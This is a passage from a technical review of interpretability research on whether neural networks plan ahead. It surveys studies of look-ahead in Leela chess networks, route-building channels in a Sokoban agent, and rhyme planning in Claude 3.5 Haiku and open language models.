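where U and V are learned matrices. This imitates how an attention head compares two positions. After layer 12, the probe picked the right square in 92% of puzzles, compared with 15% for a network with random weights. An untrained network is a weak baseline, as the Othello experiments showed. But the choice of puzzles offers some protection, because the weaker network would have missed the third move even with the right position in front of it. A simple rule applied two moves earlier would probably miss it too.

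These results come from unusually sharp positions. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply goes to the square the solver has just moved to, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. Most effects were weaker in the other puzzles, where the special weight in L12H12 mattered less than the rest of the head. Jenner and colleagues describe their evidence as support for look-ahead. They followed only the winning line in each puzzle and did not test whether Leela compares different lines, which would be closer to search.

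### Longer lines and alternatives

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) studied the same network on puzzles with five-move and seven-move solutions. Probes could find the target square of the fifth move and, much less reliably, that of the seventh, which is the solver's fourth. Patching the fifth move's target square also changed the probability of the first move in most types of puzzle.

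The size of these effects depended on which squares the moves shared. L12H12 mattered most when the opponent captured on the square the solver had just entered and the solver's next move went elsewhere. It seemed to respond to this pattern both at moves one to three and later in the line, so the network apparently uses some of the same parts for moves at different distances. The network also has more specialised parts. L12H12 was more important in lines that ended in checkmate, while L12H17, another head in the same layer, was more important in other lines.

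To study alternatives, Cruz collected 609 puzzles in which Leela gave the first moves of two different lines a probability of about one half each. Patching the target square of the third move in either line often made the first move of the other line more likely, so both continuations affected the choice.

This is evidence that the network processes more than one line, but the lines need not interact much. If each first move gets its own score, lowering one move's score raises the other's probability, because the probabilities must add up to 1. Cruz also acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

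Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found that a newer Leela network does handle candidate moves largely separately. They trained feature-based substitutes for the network's MLPs, as in the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, and also for its attention layers. For each of the two most probable moves, they identified the 100 features with the most influence. On average, only 7% of the features in the combined sets appeared in both. In positions where the network strongly favoured one move, the overlap was 1.6%.

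Switching features off gave similar results. In the same confident positions, removing a feature changed later features for the same move by 67% on average, but changed those for the other move by only 2%. The network seems to evaluate its candidate moves in parallel and to do much of the comparison when it converts their scores into probabilities. A conventional search program would instead use its results for one move to decide which line to examine next.

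### Correct moves that disappear

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, tested whether finding an algorithm in a network is enough to know what the network will do. They studied the Leela network in which Jenner's team had found look-ahead, using a version of the logit lens, a method that shows which output a network would produce if its computation stopped at a given layer. For each layer, they set the outputs of all later attention and MLP steps to zero and read off the resulting move probabilities.

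These early choices often resemble simple chess advice. In a puzzle that White wins with a knight sacrifice and a checkmate, the lens first showed queen moves, then captures, and by layer 9 a check. At layer 12 a quiet rook move ranked first, and the sacrifice overtook it only in the final output. Playing strength also rose late. In a tournament between the layers, layer 10 was rated 1082 and the complete network 2268.

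In other puzzles, the correct move ranked first in an intermediate layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten puzzles". They applied the earlier study's filters again and found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved. They also required Leela to give more than 50% probability to each of the solver's later moves once the preceding correct moves had been played. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles ended in checkmate.

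In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after the last attention step and lost its place only in the final MLP. This makes it less likely that the move had ranked first in one of the 15 layers just by luck. The network also showed signs of look-ahead on these puzzles. The third move's target square had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers, and a probe could identify that square with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

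The weight in L12H12 still contributed to the correct move. In one puzzle with a checkmate on the third move, Leela gave the right first move a probability of only 5.8%, and setting this weight to zero reduced it to 1.0%. In 61.6% of forgotten puzzles, this single weight had a larger effect than the head's other weights combined. The look-ahead mechanism was working in these positions, but later computation outweighed it.

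Most of the lost moves were risky-looking ones. Some 87% of the forgotten puzzles involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of them Leela chose a quiet move instead. To see whether this reflected a general preference for safe play, Sandmann and colleagues used scores from the chess program Stockfish for properties such as king safety. If c is such a score, s the current position, s′ₘ the position after move m and π(m) the probability of m at some layer, then

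Δc = Σₘ π(m) [c(s′ₘ) − c(s)]

is the change in that property to expect from the layer's choice. Early and middle layers favoured attack, whereas late layers gave more weight to protecting the king and reducing the opponent's threats.

The researchers then steered the network against this preference. They used ordinary positions to compute a direction that made the network give less weight to the opponent's threats, and added it at layer 13. With this change, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the solve rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. At the intervention's best strength, Leela solved 519 puzzles it had missed before and failed 129 it had solved before. Adding random directions helped much less.

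The steering result is good evidence that a preference for safe play contributes to the errors, but it doesn't separate the override from the general benefit of bolder play. Chess puzzles reward bold moves, so steering the network toward them should help even when there was no correct solution to restore. With the same intervention, the network solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had previously got right.

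The training objective does not explain the errors either. Sandmann and colleagues ran, on the forgotten puzzles, the search that generates Leela's training targets. On average, 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move, so the network's answer is wrong even by the standard it was trained on. The late preference probably helps in ordinary games, where unsound sacrifices are common, and carries over to the rare positions where the sacrifice works. The full program can correct many of these errors through search, although the final layer increases the computation this takes.

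Lin and colleagues found a similar case in their newer network. White could give checkmate by taking on h7 with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. When they suppressed a feature that detects White's own pawn on g2, the probability of the checkmate rose to 90.6%. They traced the initial low probability to an excessive weight on defence, though this detailed analysis covers a single position.

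So look-ahead can be present and affect the output without determining it. Jenner's team could not have seen this, because they kept only puzzles that Leela solved. One cannot predict a move from an algorithm inside the network without also knowing what else contributes to the final scores.

### A network that runs in a loop

In Sokoban, an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. It can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the level impossible to finish. The network researchers have studied is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). It has three layers and runs through them three times before every move, which gives it nine layers of sequential computation per move. Each run is called a tick. The network's internal state carries over from one move to the next.

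The DRC learned by trial and error from rewards for placing boxes and a small penalty for every step. Nobody gave it a model of the rules or a search procedure. Each layer's state consists of 32 grids, called channels, which match the board square by square.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activations at single squares. One probe predicted whether the agent would later enter the square and from which direction. Another predicted whether a box would leave the square and in which direction. When the predictions were drawn as arrows on the board, they formed connected routes from boxes to targets, usually with a few gaps or mistakes.

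To test whether the network uses these routes, the researchers made 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long route to the boxes and normally took the short one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long route. With this change in the third layer, the agent solved the level by the long route 98.8% of the time. The corresponding test for a box's route succeeded 80.6% of the time. With vectors from untrained probes, the success rates were 27.8% for the agent's route and 4.1% for the box's.

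Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, used difficult standard levels instead of specially designed ones. Their probe for box directions predicted more than 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. Editing the box direction in the activations changed the next push as intended in 49.3% of cases. Many failures involved pushes that would have trapped the box. Counting a success when any of the three alternative directions worked raised the figure to 82.5%. By the same measure, edits to the agent's own direction succeeded only 20.7% of the time, so the plan seems to consist mainly of routes for the boxes.

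### How a route grows

The probes show what the plan is, but not how the network constructs it. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) shows that the plan can be read without probes. In some channels, a high value at a square means that the agent will push a box there to the right. Other channels represent pushes in the other directions or the agent's own moves. The researchers counted 59 of these "path channels" among the network's 96 channels. Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the solve rate by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for 37 randomly chosen path channels.

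For example, a box might be at (1, 1) and a target at (3, 3) on an open part of the board, where (x, y) is the square in column x and row y, counting rows downwards. One possible route is to push the box down twice and then right twice.

| Stage | Segment from the box | Segment from the target |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Down at (1, 1) | Right at (2, 3) |
| After one extension | Down at (1, 1) and (1, 2) | Right at (1, 3) and (2, 3) |

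The segments now join. Two pushes down bring the box to (1, 3), where the stored direction is right, and two more pushes bring it to the target. The network has worked forwards from the box and backwards from the target at the same time.

It does this with small patterns of weights, known as kernels, that apply equally to every square. Let R and D stand for the values in a "right" channel and a "down" channel. Leaving out the network's gates, which control how much of its state it updates, the change in R at each tick looks roughly like

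a R(x − 1, y) + a′ R(x + 1, y) + b D(x, y − 1) − c D(x, y).

The first term extends a route forwards, because a box pushed right from one square arrives at the next and can continue. The second extends a route backwards from a later push. The third lets a box that arrives from above turn right. The weights for turning are smaller than those for going straight, so the network tends to keep a route straight while it can. These terms encode where a push moves a box, which is part of the rules of Sokoban.

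The last term makes directions compete. In the example, the box could also go right twice and then down twice, and both routes may appear at first. At the box's square, "right" and "down" then suppress each other until only the stronger one remains. The researchers tested this by removing the connections between the two channels on a level with two equally good routes, and both routes stayed active.

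Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. When a route leads to a dead end, the extension kernels carry these values back along the route and erase it, which leaves room for another route. When two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, separate long-term channels hold the second box's direction until the first box has passed.

Guided by this account, the researchers multiplied the extension kernels by 1.4, which stabilised longer routes. The network then solved a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. They found the same kinds of channels and kernels in four other networks they trained separately. The explanation is more complete than any given for Leela, although 21 of the 96 channels remained difficult to interpret.

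### More time instead of more layers

If each tick extends and corrects the routes, extra ticks should improve the plan. Bush and colleagues kept the agent still for five steps at the start of 1,000 levels, which gave the network 15 more ticks, and the probes became steadily better at predicting its later moves. During training, the network began to benefit from extra steps around the time it developed clear representations of its plans.

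In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues found that having the agent wait six extra steps raised its solve rate by 4.7%. The improvement was larger on hard levels. In levels that the agent solved only with extra time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have that time, often blocking the rest of the solution. The benefit fell slightly beyond 16 steps.

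The agent also sometimes walked in a circle before touching a box, despite the penalty for each move. Its plan improved faster during these circles than at comparable moments without one. Giving the network six extra steps of computation at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles. In versions trained with the option to stand still at a lower penalty, standing still replaced many of the circles. The circles therefore seem to give the network time to compute, although a few may be accidental.

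*Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) compared depth with time more directly by training Sokoban agents with roughly equal amounts of computation. The best recurrent agent had four layers and scored higher than the best non-recurrent one, which had eight. A recurrent agent with only two layers started with a less complete plan than the four-layer one but caught up over the next few moves. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a non-recurrent Sokoban network, so recurrence isn't strictly necessary, but it lets a shallow network continue an unfinished calculation.

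### Is this search?

Bush and colleagues say the DRC's method resembles a search that runs from both ends and extends several routes in parallel. They count a system as planning only if it evaluates its plans by their predicted consequences. Their evidence that the DRC does this is mainly examples in which it drops a blocked route for a longer one or assigns a box to a different target.

Taufeeque and colleagues were more doubtful in 2024, concluding with low confidence that the network did not search. They defined search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their outcomes and selecting the best. They found no sign that the network held competing plans at once, and a probe for the value of each plan failed. The thinking time a level needed also did not track the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine.

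Later work on path channels supplied some of the missing evidence by showing two routes active at once and a mechanism that chooses between them. Taufeeque and colleagues now compare a route's strength to an estimate of its value, and they call the network a mesa-optimizer, a learned system that pursues a goal of its own through internal reasoning. But a route's strength does not reflect the penalty for each step. The network tends to choose short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner, and the researchers were able to use this to make it take the longer of two routes.

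Whether this counts as search depends on whether competition between route segments counts as evaluating plans. It comes close under the 2024 definition, which allows partial plans and rough evaluations. The evidence on stepping is clearer. The DRC repeatedly applies a learned rule, in both directions, about where a push moves a box. Its path channels record where boxes will go but not the complete board after each push, so the network can extend a plan step by step without stepping a full world state forward.

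## Planned words in rhyme and prose

Leela and the Sokoban network have a fixed place for every square, so researchers knew where to look for a future move. A language model has no fixed place for a word it hasn't written yet. Any trace of that word must be in the vectors of earlier tokens, mixed with everything else those vectors encode. Rhyming couplets make the search easier because the first line determines the sound that must end the second line, several words before the model gets there.

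### Reading later words from one vector

GPT-J-6B continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New" and then "York". In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested whether the model's vector at a token such as "in" already contains information about the token two places ahead, here "York". They copied each vector into an unrelated prompt and let the model continue. With a prompt they had trained to bring out this information, the model gave the right token two places ahead in more than 48% of cases. A bigram model, which predicts each token only from the one before it, was right in 20.1%.

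The test was easier than it sounds, because Pal and colleagues used only cases in which GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, and their method supplied that token ("New") before the model had to produce the one after it. Accuracy was 95% when the model was at least 90% confident, but 26% when its confidence was below 30%. Much of what they decoded from the vectors may therefore have been the ends of familiar phrases.

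Even perfect decoding would not prove planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its later tokens, even though the sequence requires no planning. *Before the Choice* (2026) adds that a decoder may succeed because the network has stored general facts about the task, because it has just worked out what follows, or because the decoder has learned to reconstruct the answer itself.

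*ParaScopes* (2025), however, defines planning as the presence of decodable information about text the model has not yet written, whatever the mechanism. By that definition, it finds limited planning in Llama 3.2 3B.

### Preparing for later tokens

Training can lead a transformer to compute information for predicting later tokens, since later positions can read the vectors it computes now. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) call this pre-caching in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*. They use the term breadcrumbs for the other possibility, that a vector helps later because information useful for the next token is often useful for the tokens after it.

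They separated the two by changing how networks learn. Let ℓⱼ be the prediction error at position j, and θᵢ the network's weights as used at position i. Ordinary training adjusts the weights according to

Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ,

so the computation at position i also improves if it reduces errors at later positions. Wu and colleagues removed every term with j > i. The resulting "myopic" network can still read earlier vectors, but training never rewards it for making those vectors useful later.

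On an artificial task, the difference was large. At each position n, a two-layer network received a number xₙ and a switch. With the switch off, it had to output xₙ. With the switch on, it had to output

sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀).

Computing ten sines at once is hard for such a small network. It is easier to compute one sine at each position, in case it is used later, and then add them up. Ordinary networks did this even when the switch was on only 1% of the time, which meant each sine had a 90% chance of never being used. Their error was below 0.1, compared with 0.97 to 1.26 for myopic networks. Always answering zero gives an error of 1.26.

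On ordinary text, the difference between ordinary and myopic training was small. A GPT-2 network with 124 million parameters reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, where lower is better. A version that could not use earlier tokens at all reached 5.33. The myopic network therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of context, which favours the breadcrumbs explanation. In Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, pre-caching became more important as the models grew.

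Pre-caching differs from planning a word, since the network that stores a sine has not chosen a particular output. Conversely, choosing "rabbit" as a rhyme in advance may already help a model choose the next word, in which case even myopic training could favour planning the rhyme.

### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen define planning by how an internal representation affects a model's output. Suppose a model has read n tokens and has an internal representation of some later word t. The model plans forward if this representation causes it to output t at position n + k, where k is greater than 1. It plans backward if the representation also causes it to write a context that suits t. They count a model as planning only if it does both.

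The sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin" shows why the second condition matters. A model may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". This would be forward planning, but the representation has probably not shaped the word in between, because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was called. In "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", the choice of "an" over "a" does depend on the noun that follows.

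### A rabbit before the line begins

The best-known evidence for both kinds of planning comes from Lindsey and colleagues' study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which also traced the steps from Dallas to Texas to Austin. They used the same substitute for the model's MLPs, a transcoder, in which only a few features are active at once. This makes it easier to trace how one concept leads to another.

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the newline token, before the second line began. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated them. The researchers had expected to find what they call improvisation, in which the model selects a rhyming word only when it reaches the end of the line.

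The "rabbit" features also contributed to the choice of "like", through features that are active before comparisons. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the newline, the model wrote that the hunger "was a powerful habit", so the wording before the rhyme also changed. In another test, they suppressed both candidates and activated a "green" feature, trying this at one token at a time. The intervention affected the final word only when they applied it at the newline.

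They then activated "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended in the chosen word 70% of the time. One poem began "The silver moon casts its gentle light", and without the intervention, the model ended the second line in "night". With "green" activated, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The new ending doesn't rhyme, but the rest of the line leads up to it, as backward planning requires.

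Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have lacked features for the other words, or the model may not always plan. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, published in May 2026, reports evidence of planning in a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. The method translates activations into sentences, which for a simple couplet described a plan to end on "rabbit". Like probe results, these sentences don't show whether the model uses the information.

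### "An" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning in five open Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In their simplest task, the model had to continue a sentence such as "Someone who handles financial records is" with the right article. All five models usually wrote "a" where it was correct. Only the largest reliably wrote "an" where that was correct, doing so more than 80% of the time. The two smallest always wrote "a".

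Smaller models could fail even when they were able to work out what was coming. In a similar task, models had to continue "Now there" after a text in which four of five dogs had left. Models below 14 billion parameters could calculate that one dog remained but still wrote "are" instead of "is".

In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active before the article. Switching such features off lowered the probability of a correct "an". When models had wrongly chosen "a", making the features five times as strong raised the probability of "an" considerably. This also worked in the models with four and eight billion parameters, so they seem to have the beginnings of the same mechanism. When these smaller models wrongly chose "a", far fewer of the features were active.

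Changing the planning features had a much weaker effect when Hanna and Ameisen held all other features fixed, so most of the influence seems to pass through other features, such as those that promote "a" or "an". This is evidence against the simpler explanation that the "accountant" feature directly raises the probability of "an". The model therefore uses the noun to choose the word before it, although this is planning over a very short distance.

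### Couplets in open models

*What's the Plan?*, by Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), reports planning in each of 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Maar and colleagues computed a model's average activations for first lines with one rhyme, such as "-ing", and separately for first lines with another, such as "-ight". They multiplied the difference between the two averages by 1.5 and added the result to the activations at a single token near the end of a first line.

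Steering Gemma2 9B towards a different rhyme changed both the rhyming word and the words before it. After a first line ending in "wing", the model wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without steering and "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" when steered towards "-ight". Most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they produced a correct rhyme without steering.

Researchers tested for backward planning by removing the last word from the second line of a couplet, leaving, for example, "And stood for years, enduring every". They gave each model this fragment without the first line and let it choose an ending. In all 23 models, the new word belonged to the original rhyme family more often than chance, so the earlier words in the second line apparently helped set up the rhyme.

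Hanna and Ameisen used a stricter test and found little backward planning. The largest Qwen-3 model they tested rhymed about 60% of the time. At the end of the first line, they suppressed the features for one rhyme and activated those for another. In the larger models, the second line then ended in the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which showed forward planning. The words before the rhyme often changed as well, but backward planning also requires those words to suit the new rhyme.

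To find out, the researchers removed the last word from both the original line and the steered one, then had the model complete each while they steered it towards the new rhyme. Although the steered line had different intermediate words, the model was not noticeably more likely to produce the new rhyme after it than after the original. Without steering, the model completed the steered line with the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time.

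With the circuit they traced, a model can rhyme without such preparation. The model begins the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, features that indicate an approaching line ending become active and direct attention back to the end of the first line, where the model retrieves the sound it has to match. This is closer to the query-time retrieval in the box stories than to composing a line around a chosen word.

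In some couplets, the larger models used features for a specific rhyme word shortly before it appeared. When Hanna and Ameisen activated such features while models continued simple children's stories, the models sometimes produced whole phrases that fitted the word, such as "in the night" or "had a recurring dream". This happened more often in larger models, but only in a small share of cases.

### What the newline carries

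In Haiku, the planned words appeared at the newline, so several teams examined that token in open models. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. They trained linear probes to predict the rhyme word a model would choose, and compared the probes' accuracy at the newline and at the first token of the second line. The newline's advantage grew with model size. It was clear only in the largest Qwen and Llama models, but present in Gemma models of every size.

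Activation patching gave a very different picture. Ma and Rui ran a model on two couplets whose first lines ended in different words, such as "fright" and "fear", and copied activations from one run into the other. The table shows how often the second line took on the other rhyme when they copied the activations of all layers at one token:

| Model | Last word of the first line | Newline |
|---|---|---|
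| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the newline. Copying the last word's activations had a strong effect in early layers, but most of that effect disappeared around layer 30. At about the same depth, copying the newline's activations became effective, with a peak of 63% when Ma and Rui patched a single layer. Five attention heads carried most of the information from the word to the newline. The estimates come from only five pairs of prompts and vary between pairs, but the small sample and the variation can't explain so large a difference from the other models.

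The other large models also had rhyme information at the newline, but instead of using it, they continued to read the last word of the first line directly. A probe at the newline would have suggested planning in all of them.

Ma and Rui's result for Gemma3 27B agrees with that of Maar and colleagues, who could steer every model at the last word but got a pronounced effect at the newline only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. In Gemma2 9B, two attention heads read the rhyme from the end of the first line and accounted for 59% to 93% of the steering effect in four examples.

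### The same couplet in a small model

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave Haiku's carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B, which completed it with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They looked for features that pointed to a later token. Suppressing these features had to remove that token from the text and also change the next token and at least one token in between. No group of features met these conditions. The features for "habit" affected the output only when the model was about to write the word, which suggests that it was improvising.

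The same model sometimes planned when writing code. In one task, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which requires the digit 1 near the end of the instruction. A feature for this digit was already active when the model was choosing between a comma and a closing bracket. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket without writing the digit, and the program failed. The model switched between planning and improvising on similar tasks, and even from one token to the next.

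In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) reported that steering Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B towards a new rhyme worked at just one token, as it had in Haiku. But that token was the last in the prompt, with only the rhyme word left to write. Jacopin's later study, *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), found that even random features usually had their largest effect there. A sharp peak at that token therefore shows where the next word is easiest to change, but isn't evidence for or against a plan.

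Jacopin then ended the prompt at the newline, so the model had to write the whole line. In one set-up with Gemma 2 2B, activating a feature for "around" or a similar word at the newline made that word the first of the new line in 703 of 720 cases, but did not change the rhyme. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still ends in the rhyme the poem called for.

A plan might take a form that these features miss, so Jacopin also patched the newline without using features. The two poems were identical except for the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme for the fourth. Copying the newline's entire activations at every layer switched the rhyme to the other poem's in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without patching. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the experiment was large enough to detect an effect on about 1.4% of lines. The newline's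 activations did differ between the poems, so they carried some information about the third line, but the model hardly used it for the rhyme.

This patching test covered only Gemma 2 2B, because the other candidate, Llama 3.2 1B, rhymed too rarely. It also left the last word of the third line unchanged, so the model could still use it. The test therefore rules out a substantial role for the newline in this model, but not a plan that forms later, as the model writes the line.

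### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what each team counts as planning. Maar and colleagues accept steering at the last word of the first line as evidence of forward planning. But that word is already in the text, and any model that rhymes has to use it somehow. Changing its vector from one rhyme to another is much like changing the word in the prompt. The result shows that the model uses the sound it must match, but not that it has picked a rhyming word.

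Their test with the missing last word is better evidence of preparation, but a model could pass it by preparing only a few words ahead. The fragment "bathed in a golden" suggests "light" whether the model chose that word at the newline or two words before the end of the line. Such late preparation would fit the short phrases that Hanna and Ameisen found. The first line could also influence the topic of the second, and some topics favour words from a particular rhyme family.

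Scale probably matters too. Hanna and Ameisen, Maar and colleagues, and Wu and colleagues found stronger signs of preparation in larger models, and Jacopin's models had at most 2.6 billion parameters. Size can't be the only factor, since Gemma-3-27B used the newline and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B did not. Ma and Rui leave open whether architecture or training explains the difference.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest one way training could affect planning. A model trained on existing text always receives the correct earlier words, even if it predicted them badly. If it assigns a higher probability to "a" where the text has "an", the text still supplies "an" and the model can continue with "accountant". A model trained on its own output, as in reinforcement learning, must continue from the wrong article, which should do more to encourage planning. Maar and colleagues found higher planning scores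 in models with instruction training, which is consistent with this suggestion but far from proof of it.

The methods also differ in what they can detect. Lindsey and colleagues started from the word "rabbit" and traced its causes backwards. No tool for this existed for Jacopin's transcoders, so Jacopin searched for features whose output points towards rhyme words, which favours features that act on the next token. The choice of feature can strongly affect the result. In one small Qwen model, replacing a single injected feature changed the increase in the target word's probability from 3.5-fold to 33,860-fold, though the probability stayed below 1%.

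Failing to find a planning feature is weak evidence that a model doesn't plan. Nainani and colleagues required a feature that points to the exact later token, so they would have missed a model that had settled only on a sound. Jacopin's patching experiment avoids this problem and is the strongest negative result, but it covers only one small model. None of these results contradicts the finding of planning in Haiku. Outside researchers can't repeat that finding because neither the model's weights nor its transcoder is public.

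### A destination without a route

Suppose Haiku does hold "rabbit" in place from the newline onwards. It could then write the line by predicting each next word from the text so far and the target g, with probability

P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ, g).

The model can write toward "rabbit" without internally running through "His", "hunger", "was" and "like" before the line begins. At each token, it only has to choose a word that fits the text so far and still lets the line end in "rabbit". A local rule may be enough, for example that an animal often follows a comparison. The choice of "like" fits this explanation, because the "rabbit" features promoted "like" through features for comparisons in general.

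To step forward, the model would have to represent a first word, use it to compute a second, and continue until it reached the rhyme, before writing anything. The Sokoban network comes closer to this, since its activations contain the route as well as the target. In the couplets, researchers have found the planned rhyme word, sometimes with an alternative such as "habit", but not the words leading up to it.

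Ma and Rui's probes give some indirect evidence that a model can represent a rhyme word without representing the words leading up to it. On ordinary text, their probes got worse the further ahead they had to predict, and at eight tokens they did no better than a guess based on how common each token is. The rhyme word in a couplet comes about eight tokens after the newline on average, yet probes at the newline predicted it far better. A model can thus hold information about one distant word without holding much about text in general at that distance. However, the couplet probes looked only for the rhyme word, so they don't show whether the model also represented the words before it.

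Similarly, *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) finds that models reasoning step by step in text have a "myopic planning horizon," with activations that mainly support the next step rather than the whole path to the answer.

A direct test would look for the intermediate words in the activations at the newline and then edit one of them. If Haiku had stepped through its line in advance, replacing "hunger" with another noun there should change the words planned after it, and perhaps the rhyme, before the model had written any of them. If Haiku holds only the target word, "hunger" should not be present at the newline.

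## What each mechanism implies for predicting and controlling models

If Claude 3.5 Haiku holds only the rhyme word at the start of a line, someone who reads its activations there can learn where the line will end but not how it will get there. If it held the whole line, they could read the route as well, and perhaps change a word in the middle. The way a network computes something therefore affects what outsiders can foresee, read and change. For world states, the four mechanisms should differ roughly as follows:

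| Mechanism | Errors as sequences lengthen | Errors on rare combinations | Effect of editing an internal state | What a monitor could read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepping | Sharp failure after about one event per layer; in written text, errors accumulate | Few, if the network has learned the update rule | Carries over to every later state | The state after each event |
| Parallel composition | Sharp failure, at a length that multiplies with depth | Few if the method is exact; more if training covered only some combinations | Changes only the results that include the edited part | Combined effects and the final state, with gaps in between |
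| Heuristic rules | Gradual decline as exceptions pile up | Many, wherever the rule departs from the dynamics | Partial, since other rules may undo it | A draft of the state, including the rule's mistakes |
| Query-time retrieval | Depends on the number of relevant events | Many, where an event doesn't name what the question names | Changes one answer | Separate mentions before the question, one answer after it |

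These are pure cases, and most of the networks studied so far mix mechanisms.

### Errors as sequences lengthen

Within one forward pass, a stepping network can follow one more event for each extra layer. The main chain in Brinkmann and colleagues' tree network, for example, climbed one connection in each layer after the first. Extra depth helps far more when a network composes events in parallel. Merrill and Sabharwal's networks needed only about five more layers to follow twice as many events. Going from 24 to 48 layers would let a stepping network follow 24 more events, while a composing network could follow 32 times as many if the fitted trend continued.

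Both methods should be close to perfect up to their limit and fail quickly beyond it. The permutation networks that Li, Guo and Andreas trained did fail quickly, but usually near their training length, so the limit probably came from training rather than depth.

Heuristic rules have no such limit. Their accuracy falls as exceptions accumulate, much as Garg's board without flips became less accurate over the course of a game. Query-time retrieval depends on how many events bear on the question. CodeLlama's accuracy fell as more events affected the queried box. Events affecting other boxes require no extra steps, although they add to the text that attention has to select from.

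When a model steps a state forward in written text, errors accumulate. If each step is correct with probability p, independently of the others, all n steps are correct with probability pⁿ. Rahmani's code world model made about one wrong update in 1,200 when given the correct line of the program at every step. At that rate, its accuracy would fall to 50% only after more than 800 steps. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Yiu, 2026) studied twelve models and found that, in written reasoning without tools, accuracy fell to 50% after only 19 to 31 steps. That would mean one wrong step in every 28 to 45 if the error rate were constant.

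### Rare combinations

A stepping network only has to learn what each event does to each state. Five objects have 120 possible orders and 120 possible rearrangements, so it has 14,400 pairs to learn. There are about 10²⁰⁸ different sequences of 100 rearrangements, but a new sequence can consist entirely of steps the network has already learned. Rahmani's model fits this expectation because it computed the right values even for a line that it had wrongly added to the program. Othello has far too many pairs of board and move to learn one by one, so the update rule would have to generalise across squares.

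Exact parallel composition has the same advantage, because applying two of the 120 rearrangements in a row always gives another of the 120. Learned versions are less reliable. The light-switch networks of Liu, Ash and colleagues failed when they had rarely seen the total number of flips in training, even though each individual flip was familiar.

A heuristic fails on a particular kind of case, regardless of sequence length. For example, neuron L1N421 in Othello-GPT shifted discs the wrong way in the seven games where at least one of the discs it checked was "mine".

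Retrieval depends on names, so it should fail when someone empties one box into another without naming the contents. Some models scored lower on Yen and colleagues' coin task when most events were swaps, which is consistent with this prediction.

### What edits and monitors should find

Editing a stepped state should have lasting effects, because the network computes the next state from it. The random-walk taxi network came close to this: inserting an intersection usually strengthened the signal for the correct next one. In a scan, the third position may hold the order after the third event, but the network may not use it to compute the answer at the fourth. Editing it there would then change nothing later. To change the final answer, Li, Guo and Andreas had to overwrite about twice as many positions at each layer as at the previous one.

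Several heuristic rules may apply to the same square, and if an edit changes the result of one, the others can restore the old value. This may be why a later layer in Othello-GPT restored a square's original colour after Li, Hopkins and colleagues had changed it. With retrieval, the edit has to target the place where the model assembles the answer. Tang and colleagues did this by copying activations at the word "the", and CodeLlama then answered with the jade and the map.

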